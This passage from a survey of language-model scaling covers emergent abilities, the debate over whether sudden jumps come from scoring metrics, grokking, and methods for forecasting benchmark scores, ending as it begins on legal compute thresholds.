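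BIG-bench is a collection of over 200 tests for language models. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), anyone could submit a task, and the organisers wanted to extrapolate future capabilities from the results as well as measure current ones. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of the tasks by hand:

| How scores changed with model size | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Near chance, then substantially better | 67 |
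| Smooth improvement | 58 |
| No model better than chance | 45 |
| Other, including noisy results and scores that got worse | 40 |

About a third of the tasks were emergent by this definition, which agrees with Ganguli and colleagues' impression that abrupt jumps affect a minority of tasks but aren't especially rare. Sorting the tasks required judgement about what counts as near chance, and the result depended on the models available in 2022, which had the same wide gaps between sizes as before.

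Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. Relatively few arithmetic tasks were. Performance improved smoothly on five versions of a simple arithmetic test but jumped on a test called modified arithmetic. A forecaster who knew only the subject of a new test would have had little basis for predicting whether performance would improve smoothly or jump.

The 45 tasks that no model could do were just as hard to interpret. Larger models might manage some of them and never manage others, but researchers can't tell which without training those models. They had already misjudged one such case. In Word in Context, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one solved example, and OpenAI suggested that the model's basic design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design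 and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, later did better than chance.

The size at which an ability appears isn't fixed either. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not, though both were larger and trained with more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. They also report that one team first found the ability to follow written instructions only in models with at least 68 billion parameters, but it soon appeared in a model with 11 billion.

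Simple arithmetic also now requires far fewer parameters. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 7 billion on simple addition, and they scored 100% and 99% without extra training in arithmetic or in following instructions. GPT-3 had needed 175 billion parameters to add three-digit numbers with any reliability. A regulator who had used GPT-3 to estimate how large a model must be to add would have been wrong by a factor of more than 20 within five years.

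### What Ganguli and colleagues recommended

Predictable loss makes larger models a safer investment, so Ganguli and colleagues expected more developers to build them and to have strong reasons to release them before anyone knew all they could do. Their paper proposes five interventions.

One proposal was to give universities and governments enough computing power to study large models themselves, for instance through publicly funded research clouds. In 2022 a model like GPT-3 cost between one and ten million dollars to train, far less than the five billion spent on the Large Hadron Collider. Academics have less reason than companies to rush a model into use, and they bring a wider range of expertise to the search for unknown abilities.

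Ganguli and colleagues also wanted developers to improve their red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and to publish their methods. They suggested paying outsiders who find repeatable ways to break a model. They also asked for better evaluation tools, especially ones that search across many prompts for new abilities. A fixed test measures only abilities its designers had in mind, so it would not have caught the recidivism case.

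They proposed that companies experiment with outside oversight bodies and agree on voluntary standards, which governments could later turn into law. They also proposed that governments monitor the capabilities of deployed systems and support independent auditors.

None of these four measures requires a forecast, but most find abilities only after a model exists, so they provide little or no warning before training. The remaining proposal was to study how often the jumps occur, on what kinds of task, and whether any leading indicator precedes them. Ganguli and colleagues hoped that mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a network performs internally, would help answer these questions.

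## The dispute over whether abrupt capabilities come from the scoring

GPT-3's sudden improvement at arithmetic looks much less sudden if the test gives credit for partly correct answers. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many reported jumps result from the researchers' choice of metric (the rule that turns answers into a score). They accept that the published scores jumped, but argue that the models' answers were improving steadily. If so, the second step of the chain of inference, from loss to task score, may be more predictable than the examples in the previous section suggest.

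### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If the test gives credit only when all four digits are right, the expected score is $p^4$.

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all four are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.16% | 3.2 |
| 0.50 | 6% | 2.0 |
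| 0.80 | 41% | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 81% | 0.2 |

The number of wrong digits falls linearly as $p$ improves, while the all-or-nothing score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scaling laws with a simple model. If the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$, then

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad p = e^{-\ell(N)}, \qquad \text{accuracy} \approx p^{n} = e^{-n\,\ell(N)}$$

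where $n$ is the number of tokens that must all be right, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. The loss is smooth throughout, but the longer the answer, the later accuracy starts to rise.

Multiple-choice tests have a different problem. They usually give credit only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. A model that raises the right option's probability from 10% to 30% gets no credit for the improvement if it still gives a wrong option 31%.

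Small test sets make the problem worse because they can make a weak model look wholly incapable. A model with $p = 0.2$ gets one sum in 625 completely right, so it would score zero on a test of 100 sums about 85% of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. A model might get 80% of sums entirely right and every digit wrong in the rest. Its per-digit accuracy and its exact score would then both be 80%, whereas independence would give an exact score of 41%. The formula is a rough guide to the shape of the curve, which is how they use it.

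### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-bench and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered publicly, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact scoring showed the familiar jump in accuracy as model size increased. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or change to correct the answer. On that measure, the models improved smoothly with size. With a larger set of test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance under exact scoring, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

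This is good evidence that the scoring exaggerated the jump. It's weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast it, because all four models already existed and nobody used the smaller three to predict the largest. The largest was also 26 times the size of the next one down. The scoring doesn't explain the whole jump either. If three-digit addition had required getting three digits right independently, GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters would correspond to a rise in $p$ from about 43% to 93%. That is still a large improvement in the underlying skill, and there is no model between those sizes to show how gradual it was.

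The BIG-bench evidence covers many more tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that an ability that really appears abruptly should do so under every reasonable metric. To look for jumps, they compared each model series' total improvement with its typical change from one model size to the next. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible jumps. In a separate list of jumps that Wei had labelled by hand, over 92% came from just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. That percentage would be more informative if we knew what share of all BIG-bench results use those two metrics, since a very common metric would account for many of the jumps anyway.

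They also point out that about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 series of models give tens of thousands of combinations, a few of which would probably show a jump by chance.

For LaMDA, whose outputs were available, the jumps disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

Finally, they created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. In networks trained to compress and reconstruct photographs, the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the count rose sharply. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar rise when an answer was scored as correct only if several images in a row were classified correctly. These experiments show that a metric can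 produce a jump, but not that one did so in any particular language model.

Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the published ones appear to be mirages. They couldn't test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because those models were private.

### Thresholds in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found flat stretches in performance that better metrics did not remove. The team, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, trained models of 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them at intervals during training. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. All the models shared a tokeniser, a basic design and a mixture of English and Chinese training text, so their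 losses were comparable.

They plotted scores on 12 datasets against training loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the start and correlated very strongly with loss (between -0.96 and -0.99). This is some of the best support for the second step of the chain, at least within one developer's series.

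The other four datasets were MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), GSM8K (math word problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Models of all three sizes did no better than guessing on these datasets until their loss fell to about 2.2, below which their scores began to climb.

Du and colleagues then repeated the MMLU and C-Eval tests with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the right option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score by learning to spread its probability evenly, without getting any better at identifying the right answer. Before the threshold,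 none of the models scored better than 0.75.

The LaMDA result also relied on the Brier score, so some of LaMDA's smooth improvement may have come from better-judged confidence instead of better answers.

Du and colleagues found that scores stayed flat at first and then rose gradually. This is milder than the abrupt jumps others had described, but a forecaster who saw only the flat part would still have been wrong. They checked continuous metrics on only two of the four datasets, so the curve for the word problems might look smoother if the scoring gave credit for partial solutions.

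In principle, a threshold like this would turn a loss forecast into a capability forecast. With a fixed amount of data, loss follows $L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ is the floor. If an ability appears at a loss of $\eta$, the model size needed is

$$N^{*} = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

Small training runs can supply everything in this formula except $\eta$. Du and colleagues found $\eta$ by training models past it, and they offer no way to calculate it for an ability that no model has yet shown. The figure of 2.2 also depends on their text and tokeniser, so nobody can compare it with OpenAI's published losses. They add that instruction tuning can improve performance on MMLU and GSM8K.

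### Identical models with different random seeds

Developers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't tell how much of a jump in capability is luck. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in their random seed, which determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training data.

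In their main experiment, the networks were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 networks split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. As the networks got larger, the share in the successful group rose gradually. For a single seed, performance could jump suddenly or improve smoothly with size, depending on the seed.

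Suppose 20% of models trained at one size learn a skill, and 80% do at the next size up. A developer that trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, which could be mistaken for an ability that appears abruptly at the larger size. The other possible outcomes are two successes (16%), two failures (16%), and a success by the smaller model only (4%).

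Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so exact scoring alone did not cause the split.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers started with Qwen2.5, an open model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset the weights in its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most of the models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 reached roughly that level or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters did so consistently with only 10%.

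The loss on MMLU answers also split into groups, and this was very unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 0.001$). The models' ordinary language-modelling loss formed a single smooth peak, with no sign of separate groups.

The Qwen experiment is limited because models in the lower group mostly failed at a modest skill, answering in the multiple-choice format, and all the models were relearning something the original model could already do. No one knows whether full training runs of the largest models vary this much. If they do, a forecast should give the probability that a model acquires the ability, and a failed test on one model would be weak evidence about a rival's model of the same size.

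The addition experiment also matters for rules triggered by a network's size. No one-layer network learned to add longer numbers, regardless of its width. When Zhao and colleagues held the width fixed and added layers, highly successful networks first appeared at three layers, though most three-layer networks still did not succeed. A rule based on the size at which a typical run succeeds would miss these early successes.

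### Grokking and hidden progress

Abilities can also appear abruptly during a single training run, while the model's size stays fixed. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small network that shows grokking, a delayed switch from memorising examples to applying a general rule. Its task was addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

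They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right, but it did badly on the remaining pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Then its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. The loss on those pairs, which is a continuous metric, also stayed high and then dropped suddenly, so replacing accuracy with a continuous metric does not remove the jump.

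Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. It represents each number as a set of angles on a circle and adds the angles, using waves of five frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while removing all frequencies except these five reduced its loss by 70%.

Knowing the method, they could go back and look for signs of it earlier in training. They used two main measures:

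- **Restricted loss** is the network's loss when it can use only the five important frequencies. It falls as the general method improves.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are missing. It rises as the network comes to depend on the general method instead of on memory.

The network memorised its training examples during the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall while the ordinary losses stayed flat, so the general method was forming without any visible effect on the answers. The loss on unseen pairs dropped only after that, as the network shed its memorised solution.

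So there was gradual progress behind the abrupt score, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but rescoring the network's ordinary answers would not have been enough to find it. Nanda and colleagues could identify the five frequencies to track only from the finished network, and they say they could not have predicted when the switch would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers still typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. The registered grokking forecasts described earlier are a partial exception.

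*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in small language models too, with several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jumping at the same time. Scoring is a less convincing explanation when several unrelated measures change together.

### Whether a smooth metric would give a warning

Schaeffer drew a reassuring conclusion from the mirage argument. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, he said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

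That goes well beyond what the experiments showed. Schaeffer and colleagues knew which tasks to rescore because other researchers had already reported jumps on them. A regulator who wants a warning has to choose the task before the jump, find a metric that starts to move early, and check that it moves for the right reason. The Brier score shows how that last check can fail. The regulator also needs to know the level at which the ability becomes dangerous, which a smooth curve does not reveal by itself.

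Jason Wei, who led the original paper on emergent abilities, replied to common criticisms in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023). He maintains that these abilities are hard to predict from smaller models, and adds that nobody explicitly trained the models to have them. The second point is separate from the argument about scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists several current definitions of emergence, some of which concern only whether anyone trained for the ability, not how suddenly it appeared.

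All-or-nothing scoring is also often the right way to measure harm. Someone who needs the correct total gains little from an answer with one wrong digit, and an attack on a computer network may fail if any step fails. Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all succeed. A model that completes each step 80% of the time succeeds in 11% of attacks, and one that completes each step 95% of the time succeeds in 60%. If a forecaster predicts 90% per step, give or take five percentage points, the forecast for the whole attack ranges from 20% to 60%, so even a quite accurate forecast of the smooth metric leaves the harm very uncertain.

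If the model can notice a failed step and retry it once, a success rate of 80% per attempt becomes 96% per step, and the whole attack succeeds 66% of the time instead of 11%. Some failures prevent a retry, for instance by alerting the defenders. The per-step success rate at which a model becomes dangerous therefore depends on the target and the attacker's tools, so multi-step hacking tests, which a later section covers, are more informative than scores on isolated steps.

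The mirage argument is still useful to evaluators. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, and much larger test sets when only an all-or-nothing metric is suitable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that mixing easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold, and recommends checking whether a jump persists when the metric, question group or prompt changes.

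Larger test sets matter even when nobody is forecasting. A model that fails all 100 attempts at a dangerous task could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%. If its true rate were only 0.16%, the same as the weakest model's in the four-digit example, an attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts and recognise a success would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once.

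## Forecasts of benchmark scores from smaller models

A smooth metric is useful as a warning only if someone can predict its future values and convert them into a benchmark score. Since 2024, developers and academics have built several methods for doing this. These methods are accurate on some benchmarks and far off on others, and forecasters often can't tell beforehand which benchmarks they will get wrong.

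### From compute to loss to accuracy

Accuracy is hard to extrapolate directly because it tends to stay near chance, rise and then level off. The most common method therefore has two steps. Forecasters first use a scaling law to predict the task loss, which is the model's error on the text of the correct answers rather than on text in general. They then convert the predicted task loss into accuracy using an S-shaped curve, which is flat at chance when the loss is high and flattens again near a perfect score when the loss is low.

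For MMLU, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, fitted these two formulas:

$$L(N, D) = 0.45 + \frac{38.07}{N^{0.23}} + \frac{100.09}{D^{0.24}}$$

$$\text{accuracy}(L) = 1 - \frac{0.74}{1 + e^{-4.83(L - 0.62)}}$$

As before, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The task loss $L$ is in bits per byte of answer text, a unit that depends less on the tokeniser than loss per token does.

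| Task loss | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 30% |
| 1.0 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 48% |
| 0.6 | 65% |

The same error in the loss changes the accuracy forecast more where the curve is steep. Predicting a loss of 1.0 instead of 1.2 shifts the forecast by 6 points, while predicting 0.6 instead of 0.8 shifts it by 17. The formulas also imply that accuracy can never exceed about 77%, because they don't allow the loss to fall below 0.45. This limit is a good reason to check the formulas before extending them to much larger models.

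Meta used this method to forecast how its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model would do on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained small models with up to $10^{22}$ operations and extrapolated their task loss to the large model's $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, which is 3,800 times as many. Meta calls the forecast "quite accurate" and says it only slightly underestimated the final score, but shows the result in a plot without stating the error.

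To fit the accuracy curve, Meta added models from its older Llama 2 series, some of which were trained with far more compute than any of the small runs. These models provided accuracy data at losses the small models never reached. A developer whose next model will be better than every existing one has no such data to use. Meta also published the forecast after it had finished the model, and for this one test only.

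Bhagia and colleagues also published their forecast errors. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and used it to forecast the benchmark scores of two models in the open OLMo 2 series. Training the ladder took about 1% of the compute used to train those two models. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Test | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
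|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The largest errors were on ARC Challenge, the test Meta had forecast well. The ladder overestimated the task loss there and so underestimated the score. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the task loss with the loss on ordinary web text, the ARC Challenge errors fell to 0.9 and 2.5 points, but the MMLU errors rose to 1.1 and 2.6. A forecaster would have to choose between these measures before seeing the results. As a partial guide, Bhagia and colleagues report that tests on which a small model's loss fluctuated a lot near the end of training tended to be harder to forecast.

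Forecasts were also less accurate when the small models used a smaller share of the target's compute. The MMLU forecast was off by 1.3% of the true score with the full ladder, which used 3.2% of the smaller target's compute, and by about 12% with small models that used only 0.1%.

These results also depend on how the tester asks the question. Bhagia and colleagues measured the loss on each option's text and counted the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. Testers of stronger models usually list the options and ask for a letter. In that format, models score no better than chance until they have several billion parameters, so small models show no trend to extrapolate. To forecast the lettered version of MMLU, Bhagia and colleagues needed data from roughly the first half of the 7-billion-parameter model's own training run and the first quarter of the larger model's. The errors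 were then only 0.3 and 0.4 points, but the developer would already have used much of the training compute.

### Why wrong answers matter

Even a perfect forecast of the task loss would not determine the score on a multiple-choice test, because the task loss doesn't measure how much probability the model gives to the wrong answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced much of the difficulty of predicting scores to this omission. The invented example below shows the probabilities that models of three sizes give to the options for one question. The rest of each model's probability goes to text that isn't among the options.

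| Model | Probability of right answer | Probability of likeliest wrong answer | Loss on right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3% | 2% | 3.51 | Correct |
| Medium | 6% | 8% | 2.81 | Wrong |
| Large | 12% | 9% | 2.12 | Correct |

The loss falls steadily while the result goes from correct to wrong and back, because a better text predictor gives more probability to plausible answers in general, including wrong ones. Over thousands of questions some of these reversals cancel out, but the forecaster still needs to know how often the right answer will get more probability than any wrong one, which can't be worked out from the average loss on right answers.

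Bhagia and colleagues tried to fix this by forecasting a measure that compares the right answer with the wrong ones, but the error on MMLU rose from under one point to 9 points for the smaller target model and 10 for the larger. When its true value was known, the new measure predicted accuracy slightly better than the old one, but it varied so little that small errors in forecasting it became large errors in the predicted score. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a value of 0.69 corresponded to random guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy.

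### How often the trend is smooth

The accurate forecasts may not be typical. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated too much or showed no trend. The standard for predictable improvement was fairly strict, requiring a nearly straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. S-shaped jumps counted as failures, so the two-step method would presumably work on some of the 28.

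Lourie, Hu and Cho also found trends that reversed when they measured the loss on different text. One comparison involved models trained on either C4 or RedPajama, two collections of web text, and tested on CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation. When they plotted scores against the loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner, but when they plotted the same models' scores against the loss on computer code, the C4 models did.

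Small differences between experiments also changed some trends. Of the ten tasks that also appeared in another study, three showed a different trend there. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other, which gave the models more answer options.

Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to forecasting "under current practice". Neural networks were once very hard to train, but training them became routine as researchers learned how, and the three think forecasting could become routine too. Their data came from two existing projects, which may share biases they didn't notice.

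*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, partly supports that hope. It found that scaling laws for loss hold in models with as few as 4 million parameters if the models are tuned thoroughly. When the researchers tried 4 combinations of training settings per model size, no law was visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Few researchers search that widely, so poor tuning may also explain some of the irregular trends in task scores.

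But this improves forecasts of loss, not of particular abilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues warn that extrapolation still compounds small errors. They assume that models trained on the same data to the same perplexity will have the same abilities, as Du and colleagues' results suggest, but accept that those abilities may be hard to predict.

### Borrowing other developers' models

Training models in a range of sizes is expensive, and most developers release a model in only three to five sizes. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 series on eight standard tests instead of training their own. A single number per model, roughly its average score, explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Three numbers per model, which they interpret as general ability, reasoning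 and programming, explained about 97%.

If $S$ stands for these three numbers, $C$ for training compute and $y$ for the score on some harder task, their model is

$$S = \theta_f \log C + \nu_f, \qquad \ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta \cdot S + \alpha$$

The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between series because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ depend only on the task, so models from different developers can all be used to fit them.

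With so many models, some of the jumps appeared as steep but continuous curves. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, Ruan and colleagues could often use models that did only slightly better than chance to predict where scores would start rising sharply. The 20 later models in their registered test included a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama.

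They also predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model has to take a series of actions, using models that scored over 10 points lower. That forecast relied on GPT-4's own results on the standard tests. Predicting some scores from others can save a lot of testing, but this method can't be used before the model exists. A forecast that early would also have to predict the new model's standard test scores, which requires predicting how efficiently its developer will turn compute into ability.

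Ruan and colleagues say their method can predict the effect of post-training, but they tested it only on chain-of-thought prompting and choosing the most common of several answers, neither of which involves reinforcement learning.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) deal with post-training more directly in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used the scores of thousands of post-trained models to estimate, for each amount of pretraining compute, a score that 98% of models should fall below. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept exceeding it.

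A two-point miss matters because if 96% of models fall below the boundary instead of the planned 98%, twice as many exceed it, and those are the models a regulator would most want to know about. Accounting for compute also helped less than one might expect. Averaged over all six tests, the error in the share of models below the boundary was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a fixed boundary that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues limited these checks to amounts of compute found in both periods, so the checks show that the boundary can last for some months, but not that it extends to larger models.

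The exception for mathematics matters because post-training made the most difference there. Models that had only been pretrained were already close to the boundary on knowledge tests, but well below it on mathematics and following instructions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of training could raise the boundary without more compute.

### Making a hard test easier

Forecasters cannot extrapolate from small models' benchmark scores if every score is zero. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) addressed this by giving today's weaker models extra training on the task itself. The ability then appears in less capable models than it otherwise would, and how much less capable depends on the amount of extra training data. Forecasters can track this shift to estimate when a model will acquire the ability without extra training.

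Snell and colleagues write partly for policymakers, and mention deception, biological risks and malicious software agents as abilities that governments need time to prepare for. Applying the method to these abilities would mean deliberately training models to be better at them. That may be justified in a secure laboratory, but it isn't something every developer should do routinely.

Hints can make a test easier without further training. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, showed models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence each token they wrote, and recorded how accuracy rose with the amount of help. In its simplest form, their law is

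$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}$$

where $C$ is now the logarithm of compute, $H$ is the amount of help, and the forecaster estimates the three $\beta$ constants from small models. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. Because $C$ and $H$ enter the formula in the same way, help acts as a substitute for compute. Suppose the fit shows that half a solution is worth as much as 100 times the compute. If a small model scores 2% unaided and 29% with half the solution, a model with 100 times its compute should score about 29% unaided.

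Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the law mainly on Delphi, a series of models from Marin. They fitted it to models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations, then forecast how a model with 1,000 times as much compute would score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score, 25.9%. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several series and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

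The ordinary method can be very inaccurate when the small models score near zero. In one case it predicted that a model would score almost 100% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but the model scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

Some of the accuracy came from repeating the small training runs with different random seeds. The average error on Delphi was 3.3 points with several seeds for most sizes, and 10.2 points with only the original runs. All the target models already existed, so nobody has yet tested the method on a model still to be trained. The main results also leave out any series in which every model scored zero. Those cases would help show how often the method predicts an ability that doesn't appear.

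Coding agents present a similar problem, because a base model (one without post-training) usually can't operate the tools it needs. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) took successful runs by stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and found the step at which the program first passed its tests. They gave ten base models everything before that step. They measured how much probability each model assigned to the successful edit, whether it could pick that edit out from failed alternatives, and whether it could write a working edit of its own.

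All three measures ranked the base models in nearly the same order as their post-training scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The rank correlations were between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. For HumanEval, which OpenAI had forecast for GPT-4, the correlation was -0.39, so a good forecast of HumanEval scores would not have helped identify which base model would become the best agent.

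This is good evidence that some signs of an agent's later ability are already present before post-training. But ten models is a small sample, and the method ranks models but doesn't predict their scores. It also requires successful runs by stronger models, which the developer of the most capable model wouldn't have.

### Forecasts during a training run

Other methods forecast scores after training has begun. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict how scores will change over the rest of a run. It uses the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, which an average loss would hide. On 66 tasks, its mean error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curve the true future loss. The network also worked on tasks and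 series of models it wasn't trained on.

The error is small partly because the scores varied little. On MMLU, the network's error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.9 for always guessing the average score of the models used to train it. The network also gives a range for each forecast, which is more useful to a safety team than a single number. The range that should contain the true score 80% of the time did so 77.6% of the time. The largest model in these tests had 12 billion parameters.

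No single measure seems to be best for every test. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates scores within a training run using measures other than loss. Its error for a 7-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge was about 2 points, compared with 7 and 13 for two methods based on loss. On the easier version of the test, both loss-based methods were more accurate.

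A forecast made during training leaves little time to act. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* found that, in very small networks, an ability took about 1.19 times as much training to appear as its internal precursor did. If the precursor appeared on day 50 of a run, the ability would follow on about day 60. Ten days might be enough to pause the run and test the model, but not to build new security. Researchers would also have to know in advance which precursor to look for.

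### Whether anyone has forecast a dangerous capability

The methods differ in what they can reach beyond the data used to fit them.

| Method | Forward in time | Across different series of models | Through post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step forecasts | From small runs to a larger model | No | No |
| Observational scaling laws | Checked on models released later | Yes | Prompting techniques only |
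| Prescriptive scaling | To the next period, at similar compute | Yes | Yes |
| Hinted scaling laws | To larger models that already existed | No, each series needs its own fit | Works on post-trained models but doesn't predict what post-training adds |
| Coding-agent ranking | From a base model to the finished agent | Yes | Yes, but only as an order |
| Neural forecaster | To the end of a run in progress | Yes | No |

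A regulator would want all three at once, for a model larger than any yet built, and none of these methods has shown that.

None of these studies reports a forecast of a dangerous capability with a measured error. They cover exam questions, arithmetic, everyday reasoning, simple agent tasks and software repair. Software repair is the closest of these to hacking, and the result there was only a ranking. Van Adrichem and colleagues hope such forecasts will help safety teams anticipate dangerous capabilities, but they didn't try their method on safety evaluations.

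Cost is one obstacle. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt by a frontier model at a simulated network attack designed by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000, and fitting a curve takes many attempts by many models. They suggest replaying part of a successful attack as a hint and letting the model finish it, so that weaker models would sometimes succeed. Human experts could supply such attacks for skills they already have. The method would not work for an attack that no person or model has yet carried out, because there would be nothing to replay.

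## Legal thresholds set in training compute, tested by reasoning models

Nobody appears to have published a dangerous-capability forecast with a measured error, but since 2023 lawmakers have relied on a cruder forecast, the compute threshold. This is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Using a threshold means assuming that more training compute brings more risk, and that models below the threshold are safe enough to leave alone. The second assumption is worse to get wrong, because a dangerous model below the threshold may get no official attention, while the developer of a harmless model above it only has to do some unnecessary tests and paperwork.

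### The rules and their present status

| Rule | Compute test (operations) | Other tests | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than $10^{25}$ | The European Commission can also designate models below the line | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than $10^{26}$ | A lower line of $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
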